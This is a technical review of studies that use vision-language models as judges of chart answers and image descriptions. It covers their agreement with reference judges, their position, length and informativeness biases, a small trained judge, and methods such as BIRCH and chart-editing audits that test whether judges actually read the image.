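The choice of reference judge also changes which small judge looks best. Against GPT-4o on L2/L3 captions, InternLM came first at 69.7%, with Qwen2-VL-7B second by a tenth of a point. Against LLaVA-Critic-70B, LLaVA-Critic-7B came first and Qwen2-VL-7B was fifth, almost 15 points behind. The shared origin of the two LLaVA-Critic models does not seem to fully explain this. InternLM and XGen-MM also agreed much more with LLaVA-Critic-70B than with GPT-4o on these captions, and on L1 captions LLaVA-Critic-7B agreed more with GPT-4o than with LLaVA-Critic-70B.

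Similar reasoning gives a range for the average gap between the scores of the two reference judges, GPT-4o and LLaVA-Critic-70B, on L2/L3 captions. XGen-MM's scores differed from GPT-4o's by an average of 1.0 point and from LLaVA-Critic-70B's by 0.4, so the reference judges were at least about 0.6 points apart. LLaVA-Critic-7B's scores differed from theirs by 0.8 and 0.4 points respectively, so the reference judges were at most about 1.2 points apart.

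### A small check against people

To test the reference judges, two of the paper's authors scored 100 answers and captions. Their scores differed from LLaVA-Critic-70B's by an average of 0.81 points and from GPT-4o's by 0.93. Laskar and colleagues conclude that the open model could be a good substitute for human annotators where privacy rules out commercial models.

A difference of 0.12 points on 100 answers is weak evidence for preferring one reference judge, and the check used scores for single answers, so it doesn't cover the pairwise verdicts in the table. LLaVA-Critic-7B's scores differed from the reference judges' scores by 0.5 to 0.6 points on average, which is less than the reference judges differed from the people. The items were not all the same, but the comparison suggests that the small judge matched the larger models' scoring more closely than those models matched human scoring.

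How well a judge matches people can also depend on which model's output it grades. In *ChartNet* (2026), GPT-4o scored data tables that models had extracted from charts. Its scores correlated with a person's at 0.86 for the best model's tables and 0.62 for a weak model's. All the answers in *Judging the Judges* came from two models, so its agreement rates may not hold for answers from other models.

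### Order, length and following instructions

Laskar and colleagues measured position bias as a flip rate, and length bias by checking whether a judge's wrong choices correlated with answer length. They built a separate test of whether judges notice when an answer ignores its instructions.

| (%) | Position bias | Length bias | Accuracy on instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 39.6 | 76.4 | 45.5 |
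| LLaVA-Next-7B | 77.0 | 71.8 | 27.0 |
| XGen-MM-3.8B | 79.2 | 64.3 | 72.5 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 50.6 | 27.2 | 73.0 |
| InternLM-XComposer-7B | 35.9 | 24.5 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 35.8 | 21.5 | 87.0 |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 42.5 | 21.9 | 93.5 |

(The follow-up paper misprints InternLM's two bias figures as its scores for instruction following and format. The figures here come from the first paper.)

Even the steadiest judge changed its verdict on more than a third of pairs. LLaVA-Next changed its verdict on 77.0%, which is hard to reconcile with its high agreement rates. When a verdict changes with the order, at most one of the two verdicts can match a fixed reference, so a judge that changes on 77% of pairs can match the reference on at most 61.5% of them, averaged over both orders. LLaVA-Next's reported agreement averages 75.4%. If the two figures describe the same comparisons, the reported rate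 must come from the order in which it agreed more often with the reference, and its agreement in the opposite order would be below 48%. The same calculation gives nearly the same result for XGen-MM.

This could happen if one model's answers usually came first and were usually better. A judge that always picked the first answer would then look accurate without reading the chart. The reference judges may have had a position bias too, which would raise agreement further if they saw the answers in the same order.

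In one of the paper's examples of such a change, a chart gives the number of hospital beds in Poland from 2003 to 2018. One caption describes a steady increase to about 200,000, and the other describes a stable number in the United States. LLaVA-Critic-7B picked whichever caption came first. Its rationale described the chart as showing a steady increase when that caption was first, and a relatively stable number when the order was reversed.

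LLaVA-Critic-7B had the highest agreement rates but also the highest length bias, at 76.4%. The paper doesn't define this measure precisely. If it is the share of the model's wrong choices that went to the longer answer, the model wrongly chose the longer answer in about 16% of all pairs, since it differed from the references on about 21%. In one example, the prompt asked for conciseness, but the model chose a caption that listed Super Bowl payments year by year over a short summary of the trend. Informativeness bias, which a later section covers, could also explain that choice.

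The instruction-following test almost reverses the ranking. Laskar and colleagues took 400 charts, wrote detailed instructions for each, and prepared two answers with similar content, only one of which followed the instructions. For example, one instruction asked for a program without comments that calculates a ratio from the chart. Both programs did the same calculation, but one contained comments. mPLUG-Owl3 reached 93.5% accuracy and Qwen2-VL-7B 87.0%, while LLaVA-Critic-7B reached 45.5%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

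Formatting is probably not the main reason, because Laskar and colleagues rewrote their script for this test to accept less tidily formatted replies. They suggest that LLaVA-Critic's training data lacked such cases. Length bias may also have contributed. In the example, the answer that breaks the instructions is the longer one, and the two judges with the best scores on this test also had the lowest length bias. XGen-MM is an exception, with a high length bias and a good score.

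### What happens when the criterion changes

The follow-up study gives separate agreement rates for two criteria on OpenCQA. It also tests a prompt for both verdicts in one reply, which takes less compute. The rates below are averages over the two reference judges, and the last column covers both pairs and scores.

| Agreement (%) | Factual correctness, separate prompt | Informativeness, separate prompt | Factual correctness, combined prompt | Informativeness, combined prompt | Correct format, combined prompt |
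|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 69.7 | 83.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaVA-Next-7B | 62.9 | 81.4 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| XGen-MM-3.8B | 57.1 | 76.6 | 19.8 | 68.3 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 60.1 | 73.4 | 10.4 | 70.9 | 75.0 |
| InternLM-XComposer-7B | 60.4 | 68.8 | 7.8 | 27.5 | 34.9 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision-3.8B | 29.7 | 64.3 | 21.7 | 71.8 | 92.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 29.1 | 69.9 | 5.2 | 39.2 | 44.3 |

With separate prompts, every judge in the table agreed with the references less often on factual correctness than on informativeness, even though correctness seems less a matter of taste. A judge can often tell which answer contains more information from the text alone, but it has to read the chart to check the facts. Ties may also lower agreement on correctness. If both answers are correct, the right verdict is a tie, and a judge that always picks a winner will miss it.

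The first study has similar evidence for scores on L1 captions. All ten judges that Laskar and colleagues compared on both criteria were further from LLaVA-Critic-70B on factual correctness than on informativeness. LLaVA-Critic-7B, for example, was 0.6 points away on correctness and 0.3 on informativeness. The paper reports that differences between criteria were not statistically significant. However, a paired t-test on the ten published pairs of figures gives a p-value below 0.001, so the difference is unlikely to be chance.

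The combined prompt had a much larger effect. LLaVA-Critic-7B's agreement, averaged over the two criteria, fell from 76.8% to 0% because none of its replies had the correct format. In a published example, two models answered a question about internet users, and one confused broadband users with dial-up users. LLaVA-Critic-7B identified the mistake and concluded that the other answer was better on both criteria, but it put this conclusion after the JSON, where the script expected no text. It also entered the mistaken answer as the winner on factual correctness, directly above an explanation of why that answer was wrong. A program that read only the winner's name would therefore get the verdict wrong, although a person reading the whole reply could work out the overall verdict.

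Other judges made smaller formatting errors. InternLM left out quotation marks, and LLaVA-Next wrote two separate JSON objects where the prompt asked for a list. A more tolerant script could repair these replies.

Bad formatting doesn't fully explain the drops in agreement. Both verdicts come in the same reply, so an unreadable reply lowers agreement on both criteria. But XGen-MM's agreement fell by 37 points on factual correctness and only 8 on informativeness, and most of its replies had the correct format. Qwen2-VL-7B's results were even more uneven. The follow-up reports that both Qwen models sometimes labelled both verdicts "informativeness", which left no verdict on correctness. Judges may also tend to pick an answer as more correct because they have just picked it as more informative. The published rates aren't enough to tell how often either happened.

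Giving the judges a reference answer made little difference on average. In the first study, nine of eleven judges agreed with GPT-4o slightly more often on OpenCQA without one, but Laskar and colleagues found no significant difference overall. A single judge may still depend on whether it sees a reference answer. InternLM's agreement fell from 67.5% to 62.1% when it was given one, while mPLUG-Owl3's rose from 58.2% to 63.5%, and opposite changes like these nearly cancel out in the average.

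In *Lost in Translation*, Laskar and colleagues found that two Qwen3-VL models lost 2.2% and 4% in accuracy when the prompt asked for a verdict without a reason. Their usual prompt puts the reason after the verdict, so writing the reason could not have influenced the verdict. The drop must have come from removing the request for a reason or from some other difference between the prompts.

### Training a small judge on a larger judge's verdicts

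Because small judges so often failed to meet the task's formal requirements, Laskar and colleagues also trained one in the follow-up. They started from Qwen2-VL-2B, which had matched the references on only 3% of L2/L3 pairs, and called the result ChartJudge-2B. It needs about 8 GB of graphics memory, compared with 24 GB for the 7-billion-parameter judges, and produces text nearly twice as fast.

The training data for ChartJudge-2B came from Chart-to-Text, a different set of charts and captions. GPT-4V and a small Microsoft model called Phi-3 wrote the answers, and Gemini-1.5-Pro judged them. Gemini also wrote questions for some of the charts so the data would include question answering. ChartJudge-2B learned from 9,725 examples to reproduce Gemini's verdicts and explanations. None of the three models that produced this data wrote the test answers or served as a reference judge, so ChartJudge-2B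 could not score well just by copying habits it had learned from a reference judge.

| | Qwen2-VL-2B | ChartJudge-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement, OpenCQA | 54.0% | 61.7% |
| Pairwise agreement, VisText L1 | 27.2% | 64.6% |
| Pairwise agreement, VisText L2/L3 | 3.0% | 52.3% |
| Error distance of scores, OpenCQA | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Error distance of scores, VisText L1 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Error distance of scores, VisText L2/L3 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
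| Correct format | 78.9% | 95.9% |
| Average of position and length bias | 63.5% | 79.5% |

Pairwise agreement rose on all three sets, partly because more replies were readable, but scores moved further from the references on two of them. Laskar and colleagues suggest that Gemini-1.5-Pro uses the 1-to-5 scale differently from the reference judges, which would make its scores poor predictors of theirs even where it ranks answers similarly. They recommend ChartJudge-2B only for pairwise comparison.

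Its biases are a problem there as well. Its position bias and length bias average 79.5%, so neither can be below 59%. A developer using it to compare an old model with a new one would at least have to run every comparison in both orders.

A second version was trained on 2,827 examples with combined prompts. When given the combined prompt, its average agreement was 46.9%, compared with 22.2% for the model without this training. Phi-3.5-Vision, which also lacked this training, reached 46.7%.

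The improvement on charts did not extend to molecules. Laskar and colleagues had ChartJudge-2B compare about 3,000 pairs of molecule descriptions, with GPT-4o as the reference judge. ChartJudge-2B agreed with GPT-4o on 49.5% of pairs, while Qwen2-VL-2B without the chart training agreed on 80.3% and Qwen2-VL-7B on 90.6%. Training a model on one task can damage its ability at another, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Laskar and colleagues propose a short round of further training for each new field, but they did not test this on molecules.

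### Newer judges

*Lost in Translation*, from April 2026, is the closest successor to these studies. For the chart questions, Laskar and colleagues reused the OpenCQA answers by Gemini-1.0-Pro and Claude-3-Haiku, with GPT-5 as the only reference judge. Fifteen open models compared the answers with no ties allowed, and the results are averages over both answer orders. In English, InternVL-3.5-14B matched GPT-5's choice on 71.1% of pairs and Qwen3-VL-32B on 70.9%. Both did worse in each of the 24 other languages tested.

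LLaVA-Critic-7B, the best small judge in the first study, agreed with GPT-5 only 56.0% of the time. The drop shows how much a judge's apparent quality can depend on the reference judge, the prompt, the rule on ties and the treatment of order. Because all four changed at once, it doesn't show how far GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o.

InternVL-3.5-14B and Qwen3-VL-32B have nearly equal scores, but they could have disagreed with each other on anywhere from almost none to 58% of the English pairs. The study doesn't report the actual figure.

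This study measures position bias as the difference between a judge's accuracy in the two answer orders. On charts, the difference is 6.2 percentage points or less for every judge. These figures look much better than those of the first study, which measured something else. But if the better answer comes first in half of the pairs, a judge that always picks the first answer is right half the time in either order, so the difference is zero despite the bias.

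Three people checked 300 of GPT-5's verdicts, and at least two of them agreed with the verdict 93.5% of the time. The reference judge therefore has better support here than in the first study. But as in the work of Chen and colleagues, people may accept a verdict they would not have reached on their own.

No published study seems to compare the newest commercial models as judges of open-ended written answers about charts. The closest comparisons from 2026 cover related tasks, and the judges disagree much more in some than in others.

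The disagreement almost disappears when judges only have to match a short answer to a known one. In *Chartographer* (2026), three judges received a question, the correct answer and a model's answer, and decided whether the two answers were equivalent. Any two judges agreed on about 98% of decisions, and all three agreed on 97.2%.

Scoring with a rubric leaves judges more room to disagree. In *ChartAnno* (2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1,500 sets of annotations that five models had added to charts. The rank correlation between two judges' scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.94, depending on the criterion and the model being graded. It was above 0.86 for every model's overall scores, but only 0.60 to 0.68 for the semantic consistency of GPT-5.4's annotations. Rank correlation doesn't capture whether one judge was stricter than another, so the scores themselves may have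 differed more.

The largest differences between commercial models appear in *ChartJudgeBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of program-drawn charts. *ChartJudgeBench* gave 26 judges 1,003 pairs of charts in which one chart had a single planted flaw, such as a wrong scale or overlapping text. A judge got credit only if it picked the better chart in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%. Gemini-3-Pro scored 95.0%, GPT-5.2 79.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 53.6%. Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore disagreed, in one or both orders, on at least 41% of pairs. Gemini-3-Pro had also written the code for the flawed charts, which may have given it an advantage.

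Wu and colleagues also asked the judges to accept or reject 315 attempts to copy a chart. Gemini-3-Pro was right on 75.6% and GPT-5.2 on 74.3%, but they tended to make different kinds of mistakes. Gemini-3-Pro accepted 94% of the good copies and 42% of the bad ones, while GPT-5.2 accepted 65% and 16%. They must have disagreed on at least 27% of the attempts, mostly because Gemini-3-Pro was more lenient.

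## When the more detailed answer is wrong

A judge model was given a photograph of a park bench and two answers to the question of what the park is called. One answer was that the name isn't visible, which is correct. The other was a name, with the false claim that it appears on the bench. People preferred the first answer, but the model picked the second. When the model had to answer the question itself, its answer was that the image contained no sign with the park's name.

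Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) use this example in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* to introduce informativeness bias. They argue that this bias draws judges' attention away from the image. They tested the idea on 7,756 pairs of answers from MLLM-as-a-Judge, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, and 1,247 pairs from VL-RewardBench.

### How much the image adds

The image reliance score is a judge's accuracy with the image minus its accuracy when it sees only the question and the answers. A judge that matches people's preferences on 70 of 100 pairs with the image and on 62 without it has a score of 8 points. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o reached 66.45% with the image and 65.46% without it, a difference of 0.99 points. The other judges' scores were also low:

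| Image reliance score (points) | MLLM-as-a-Judge | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 3.20 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1.98 | 2.54 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 2.82 | 4.02 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.89 | 2.13 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | −1.01 | 2.52 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | −0.13 | 1.88 |

The score measures only the net change in accuracy, so it can't establish Zou and colleagues' conclusion that judges are "nearly blind to images". If the image corrects 110 verdicts out of 1,000 and makes 100 correct ones wrong, the score is 1 point, the same as if it corrects 10 and changes nothing else. By the limits in the first section, GPT-4o's verdicts with and without the image could have differed on anywhere from 1% to 68% of pairs. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, add that the comparison doesn't separate the effect of removing the image from the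 effect of what the image shows. Their tests, covered in the next section, indicate that most judges do read the image.

Newer judges differ widely in how much they lower their scores when the image is missing. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) had 26 models score answers from 1 to 10, then replaced the image with a black one and measured how far the score fell as a share of the largest possible fall, so a drop from 9 to 5 counts as 0.5. The average was 0.91 for Gemini-3-Pro, 0.68 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.19 for GPT-5.1. With an unrelated image instead, the averages were 0.96, 0.96 and 0.30, so GPT-5.1 lowered its scores only modestly even when the answer had nothing to do with the image.

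### Measuring informativeness bias

To measure the bias, Zou and colleagues divided the pairs into two groups. In the first, people preferred the more informative answer. In the second, they preferred the less informative answer, which suggests that the other one contained an error. Informativeness bias is the judge's accuracy on the first group minus its accuracy on the second. A judge that is right on 90% of the first group and 60% of the second has a bias of 30 points. One that always picks the more informative answer has a bias of 100 points, and one that picks at random has a bias of zero.

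These are the results on MLLM-as-a-Judge:

| | Accuracy, more informative answer preferred (%) | Accuracy, less informative answer preferred (%) | Informativeness bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 82.2 | 29.3 | 52.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 80.4 | 33.3 | 47.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 79.9 | 39.3 | 40.6 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6 | 39.1 | 29.5 |

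Phi-4-multimodal, a small Microsoft model, has the lowest bias in the table but also the lowest overall accuracy. It did no better than Gemini when the more informative answer was wrong, and much worse when that answer was right.

People preferred the more informative answer in 68% of the pairs. Out of 100 typical pairs, GPT-4o was right on about 58 of the 68 where people preferred the more informative answer and on 8 of the other 32, so it picked the more informative answer about 82 times. Always picking the more informative answer would have been right 68% of the time, without looking at any image. None of the eight judges Zou and colleagues tested did better than that with an ordinary prompt. The best, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.6%.

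Zou and colleagues then removed pairs until the two groups were the same size. Accuracy fell to around 55%, not far above guessing. The averages of the two accuracies in the table are similar, at 55.8% for both GPT-4o and Llama and 59.6% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Zou and colleagues think the balanced test better reflects the judges' real performance, but the right balance depends on the models being graded. Detail will mislead a judge less often if those models rarely invent things.

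Removing the image increased informativeness bias by up to 18.6 points. Zou and colleagues treat the higher image reliance score in the group where detail was misleading as further support, but this is arithmetically the same finding, because the increase in bias equals the difference between the two groups' reliance scores. The group scores also show that the image had more influence than the overall reliance score suggests. With this benchmark's mix of pairs, a judge with an overall score of 1 point and a difference of 18.6 points between groups would gain almost 14 points from the image where detail misleads and lose about 5 points elsewhere.

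More informative answers tend to be longer, so length bias may partly explain the result. To test this, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o lengthen the shorter answer in each pair with repetition and wordier phrasing, without adding information. They kept only the pairs in which the two answers then differed by no more than about five words. The bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points for GPT-4o, from 52.9 to 40.2 for Llama, from 40.6 to 33.7 for Gemini-2.5-Flash and from 60.2 to 36.7 for LLaVA-1.6-34B.

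Most of the bias therefore remained, though the padding may have affected the result. If the judges penalised its repetition, they had a new reason to prefer the other answer, which was usually more informative. Length itself can also affect judgments. When Lee and colleagues added filler to answers without changing their content, some judges strongly preferred the padded versions.

### What the labels can show

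The measurement depends on GPT-4o, which labelled the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image. People checked 100 pairs from each benchmark and agreed with GPT-4o on 91% and 94% of them, with kappas of 0.82 and 0.88. The labels are fairly reproducible, but they reflect more than the amount of detail. The prompt also listed helpfulness, relevance and depth as criteria, and its definition of informativeness included completeness and even conciseness. GPT-4o was therefore close to choosing the answer that looks better to someone who can't see the image. A high informativeness bias then means that a judge with the image often picks the answer GPT-4o would pick without it.

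GPT-4o produced the labels, so when it is also the judge, tendencies common to both tasks could inflate its bias. This is unlikely to be the main cause of its bias, since LLaVA-1.6-34B had a slightly higher bias under the same labels.

Human annotators have a bias of zero because their choices define the correct verdict in both groups, which makes their accuracy 100% in each. The zero does not show whether people overvalue detail. Zou and colleagues corrected some human labels before their tests, and one of their examples suggests that people sometimes do. For a photograph of a street lined with flags, annotators had preferred an answer that counted 27 flags to one that described them as too many to count, although there were clearly far more than 27. To measure people's own bias, a second set of annotators would have to judge the same pairs, with the first set's choices as the standard.

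Errors in the human labels can also create an apparent bias, because they make up a larger share of the second group. Suppose people had mislabelled a random 10% of the pairs, and the more informative answer was still labelled better in 68%. About 23% of the labels in the second group would then be wrong, compared with 4% in the first. A judge that was always right would appear to have a bias of about 19 points. That is too little to explain the 40.6 to 59.0 points of the three best-known judges, and the corrections should have reduced the problem. But Zou and colleagues made the corrections themselves, knowing what they hoped to test, and don't say how many labels they changed.

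GPT-4o was right on only 26.3% of the pairs in the second group. A judge that guessed would be right half the time, so difficulty alone can't explain the result, though these pairs may be harder because a judge often has to find an error in the image to get the verdict right.

### Can the judge see the error?

In the park bench example, the model could answer the question but didn't apply that answer when judging. Zou and colleagues give examples of this but don't measure how often it happens. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*. They changed a visual detail in correct answers, such as a colour, a count or a position, while keeping the style and reasoning the same. To be correct, the judge had to prefer the original. They also asked the judge the visual question directly.

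| | Wrong verdict and wrong direct answer (%) | Wrong verdict but correct direct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0 | 16.4 |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 9.4 | 14.1 |

More than half of each judge's wrong verdicts were on questions that the judge could answer. This supports the claim that judges fail to use what they can see. It also weakens the case that a preference for more informative answers is the only cause of the errors, because the altered answers contained about as much detail as the originals.

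One of Zou and colleagues' examples suggests another cause. The question is what is written at the top of the left page of an open book. A short answer gives the correct title. A longer answer gives a photo caption instead and places the title on the right page. GPT-4o preferred the longer answer and wrote in its rationale that the title was on the right page. When it answered the question itself, it placed the title on the left. GPT-4o may have reported the wrong page because it had read the longer answer, rather than noticing the error and valuing the extra detail more.

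Training may contribute to both problems. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) found that reward models for images learn shortcuts based on text alone, which work on data like their training data but fail on other data.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept each answer fixed and added an explanation supporting it, so it didn't need informativeness labels. Fourteen judges, including several from 2026, accepted or rejected each answer. On average, they rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers without explanations and 29.7% with plain explanations. On chart questions alone, the rejection rate fell by 8.2 percentage points.

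The judges also rejected fewer correct answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%, so they had become more willing to accept both correct and incorrect answers. Generic text with no information about the question didn't have this effect, so length is an unlikely cause. The test had judges assess one answer at a time, but in a pairwise comparison both answers may come with explanations, and their effects could partly cancel.

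Some of the newer judges did not follow the pattern. When a plain explanation was added, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate for wrong answers rose from 61.5% to 67.7%, and GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 28.1% to 38.5%. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 35.4% to 27.1%, and the rate for InternVL3.5-8B, an open model, fell from 41.7% to 10.4%. The test had only 96 wrong answers, so the two increases amount to six and ten answers, and GPT-5.6 Luna showed the usual decline on a separate dataset.

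### How the same bias can split two judges

Two judges that read a chart the same way and both favour detail can still disagree if one favours it more strongly. In the electric bicycle example from the first section, Answer B gives more detail than Answer A but makes a false claim about 2023. Suppose both judges notice the error and take off 1.5 points for it. If the first judge adds 2 points for the extra detail and the second adds 1, the first picks B and the second picks A.

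This explanation is an inference, because Zou and colleagues did not compare the judges' verdicts pair by pair. The reported accuracies do show that GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash disagreed on at least 7.8% of all pairs, because their accuracies differ by 5.4 points in the first group and 13.0 points in the second. The half-point gap in their overall accuracy would, on its own, require disagreement on only 0.5% of pairs. In both groups, GPT-4o picked the more informative answer more often than Gemini did, as the explanation predicts.

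For GPT-4o and Phi-4-multimodal, the same calculation gives at least 15%. But Phi-4-multimodal may guess more often, and any two judges can disagree because only one of them sees the error. Accuracy figures can't distinguish these causes from a difference in how much weight the judges give to detail.

### Correcting the answers before comparing them

Zou and colleagues propose a procedure called BIRCH, in which the judge checks the candidate answers against the image before it compares them:

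1. The judge receives the image, the question and both answers, with a warning that the answers may be wrong. It corrects whatever conflicts with the image and removes claims that the image can't support, noting why. In one example, it changes "Boeing 747" to "a commercial airliner" and explains that the exact model is uncertain.
2. In the same reply, the judge merges the two corrected answers into one text, the anchor. Where both answers cover the same point, it keeps the more accurate and detailed version.
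3. In a second request, the judge receives the image, the question, the original answers and the anchor. It compares the original answers with the anchor and picks the better one.

*RevisEval* (2024) had used a similar method for text, with a revised version of the candidate answer as the reference.

The anchor differs from an ordinary reference answer because it covers the details that the candidates mention. For comparison, Zou and colleagues had each judge write its own answer to the question and use that as the reference. This is weaker than the known correct answers in earlier sections, since nobody had verified it. The table gives accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge, with BIRCH's gains on both benchmarks:

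| | Ordinary prompt (%) | Own answer as reference (%) | BIRCH (%) | BIRCH's gain (points) | Gain on VL-RewardBench (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 65.1 | 75.8 | 9.3 | 5.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 66.9 | 68.3 | 73.4 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 67.6 | 69.2 | 73.4 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.3 | 63.2 | 75.1 | 9.8 | 5.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4 | 66.2 | 71.2 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
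| Phi-4-multimodal | 59.2 | 59.1 | 63.1 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56.2 | 53.3 | 59.5 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.0 | 58.0 | 61.5 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

The judge's own answer helped the Gemini models a little and made several others worse. For GPT-4o, it raised accuracy by 5.5 points on pairs where detail was misleading but lowered it by 4.6 points on pairs where the more informative answer was right. There are about twice as many pairs of the second kind, so overall accuracy fell.

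The loss came from correct details missing from the reference. In one example, the question asks for the make of a car. Both candidate answers correctly say Volkswagen, and one adds that the car is probably electric or hybrid because it has a charging cable attached. When Gemini-2.5-Flash used its own answer as the reference, which mentioned only the make, it judged the extra detail to be speculation. With the BIRCH anchor, which included the cable, it chose the more detailed answer, as people had.

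A judge that uses its own answer as a reference also needs an extra request, so the extra request alone doesn't explain BIRCH's advantage. BIRCH roughly doubled the time per comparison for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds.

Simpler instructions have also helped, though unevenly. When Cai and colleagues told judges to answer the question themselves before assessing an answer with a persuasive explanation, the judges rejected 13% more wrong answers. Asking judges to decide conservatively raised rejections by 25%. That request raised Gemma 3 12B's rejection rate by 22.7 percentage points but lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by 1 point.

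BIRCH reduces the bias but doesn't remove most of it. GPT-4o's bias fell from 59.0 to 44.8 points, Llama's from 52.9 to 35.9, and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 40.6 to 31.4. With BIRCH, GPT-4o still chose the more informative answer on 54.7% of the pairs where people preferred the other one.

The method also depends on the judge's ability to correct the answers. GPT-5 gave Gemini-2.5-Flash's anchors an average score of 4.4 for correctness, compared with 3.1 and 3.2 for the candidates. But GPT-5 may itself favour informative text, and the anchors combine the details of two answers, so its scores may overstate the anchors' accuracy.

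In one failure, GPT-4o judged two answers about a bar chart of TikTok likes. The correct figure for Charli D'Amelio is 5,200 million. One answer gives that number in a single sentence, while the other describes the chart at greater length but gives 5.2 million. GPT-4o copied the 5.2 million into its anchor, then chose the longer answer because its figure matched the anchor.

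## Changing the chart to see whether the verdict follows

Another way to test whether a judge uses a chart is to keep the answer fixed and change the chart so that a false statement in the answer becomes true. A judge that checks the answer against the chart should then change its verdict. Khanbayov and Kurban audited nine judges this way on 100 items from ChartQA and 104 from HallusionBench, a set of questions about illusions and other images that lead models to invent things. They also used 16 yes-or-no MathVista questions about bar charts and 22 ScienceQA questions about a coloured state on a US map.

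### One question, two charts

The electric bicycle chart from the first section can illustrate the test. Suppose the question is "How much higher were sales in 2022 than in 2020?" The true values are 38,000 and 18,000. The judge grades reasoning traces, which are answers that include their steps:

- Correct trace: "The 2022 bar is at 38,000 and the 2020 bar is at 18,000, so the difference is 20,000."
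- Corrupted trace: "The 2022 bar is at 38,000 and the 2020 bar is at 27,000, so the difference is 11,000."

The arithmetic in the corrupted trace is consistent with its false value, so a judge can't find the error from the text alone. The researchers then make a second chart in which the 2020 bar really is at 27,000.

| | Original chart, 2020 bar at 18,000 | Edited chart, 2020 bar at 27,000 |
|---|---|---|
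| Correct trace | true | false |
| Corrupted trace | false | true |

The judge gives each trace a score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict to accept or reject it. The Verdict Grounding Score uses only the corrupted trace:

Verdict Grounding Score = share of verdicts that change after the edit − share that change after a harmless re-encoding

Re-encoding creates a new image file without altering the chart, but some verdicts change anyway. Subtracting the share of verdicts that change after re-encoding from the share that change after the edit corrects for this instability. On ChartQA, GPT-4o changed 35% of its verdicts after the edit and 8% after re-encoding, so its score is 0.27. A judge that ignores images scores 0, and one that changes its verdict after every edit but never after re-encoding scores 1. The score doesn't measure accuracy, since a judge that accepted every false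 trace and rejected every true one would also score 1.

The detection rate, which uses only the original chart, is the share of items on which the judge scores the correct trace above the corrupted one. If the text gives no clue about which trace is correct, a judge that ignores the chart will favor the correct trace no more often than the corrupted one, so its detection rate can't exceed 0.5. The rate will be lower if the judge often gives both traces the same score.

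### Why a judge that reads the chart can score low

Suppose a judge reads the 2020 bar on the original chart correctly, as 18,000. It rejects the corrupted trace, which gives 27,000. What happens on the edited chart depends on the judge's second reading:

1. If the judge reads the bar as 27,000, it accepts the trace, and its verdict has changed.
2. If the judge still takes the bar to be at 18,000, it rejects the trace again, and its verdict stays the same.

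A judge that rejected the trace without looking at either chart would also give the same verdict twice, so a low Verdict Grounding Score can mean either that the judge missed the edit or that it never looked at the charts. The detection rate helps distinguish the two, because only a judge that looks at the original chart can regularly rank the correct trace first.

Khanbayov and Kurban also estimate how many edits a judge misses. They assume that the judge's reading of a single value settles the verdict, that a misreading of the original never happens to match the planted value, and that the judge holds both traces to the same standard. The detection rate then equals the share of original charts the judge reads correctly. The share of verdicts that change after the edit equals the share of edited charts it reads correctly. The difference between the two is the rate of missed edits:

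missed edits = detection rate − Verdict Grounding Score − share of verdicts that change after re-encoding

For GPT-4o on ChartQA, this gives 0.58 − 0.27 − 0.08 = 0.23. By this estimate, GPT-4o read 58% of the original charts and 35% of the edited ones, so it read about 60% as many charts after the edit as before. The median of this ratio across all nine judges on ChartQA and HallusionBench is 0.54. These are net figures, because charts that a judge misreads at first but reads correctly after the edit offset the edits it misses.

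### Results for the nine judges

Each judge graded the corrupted trace and another trace with correct chart values but a faulty reasoning step. The third column gives the share of these logical errors that each judge detected. VisualPRM-8B is an open model trained to score individual reasoning steps.

| | Verdict Grounding Score, ChartQA | Detection rate, ChartQA | Logical errors detected, ChartQA | Verdict Grounding Score, average of four sets | Detection rate, average of four sets |
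|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
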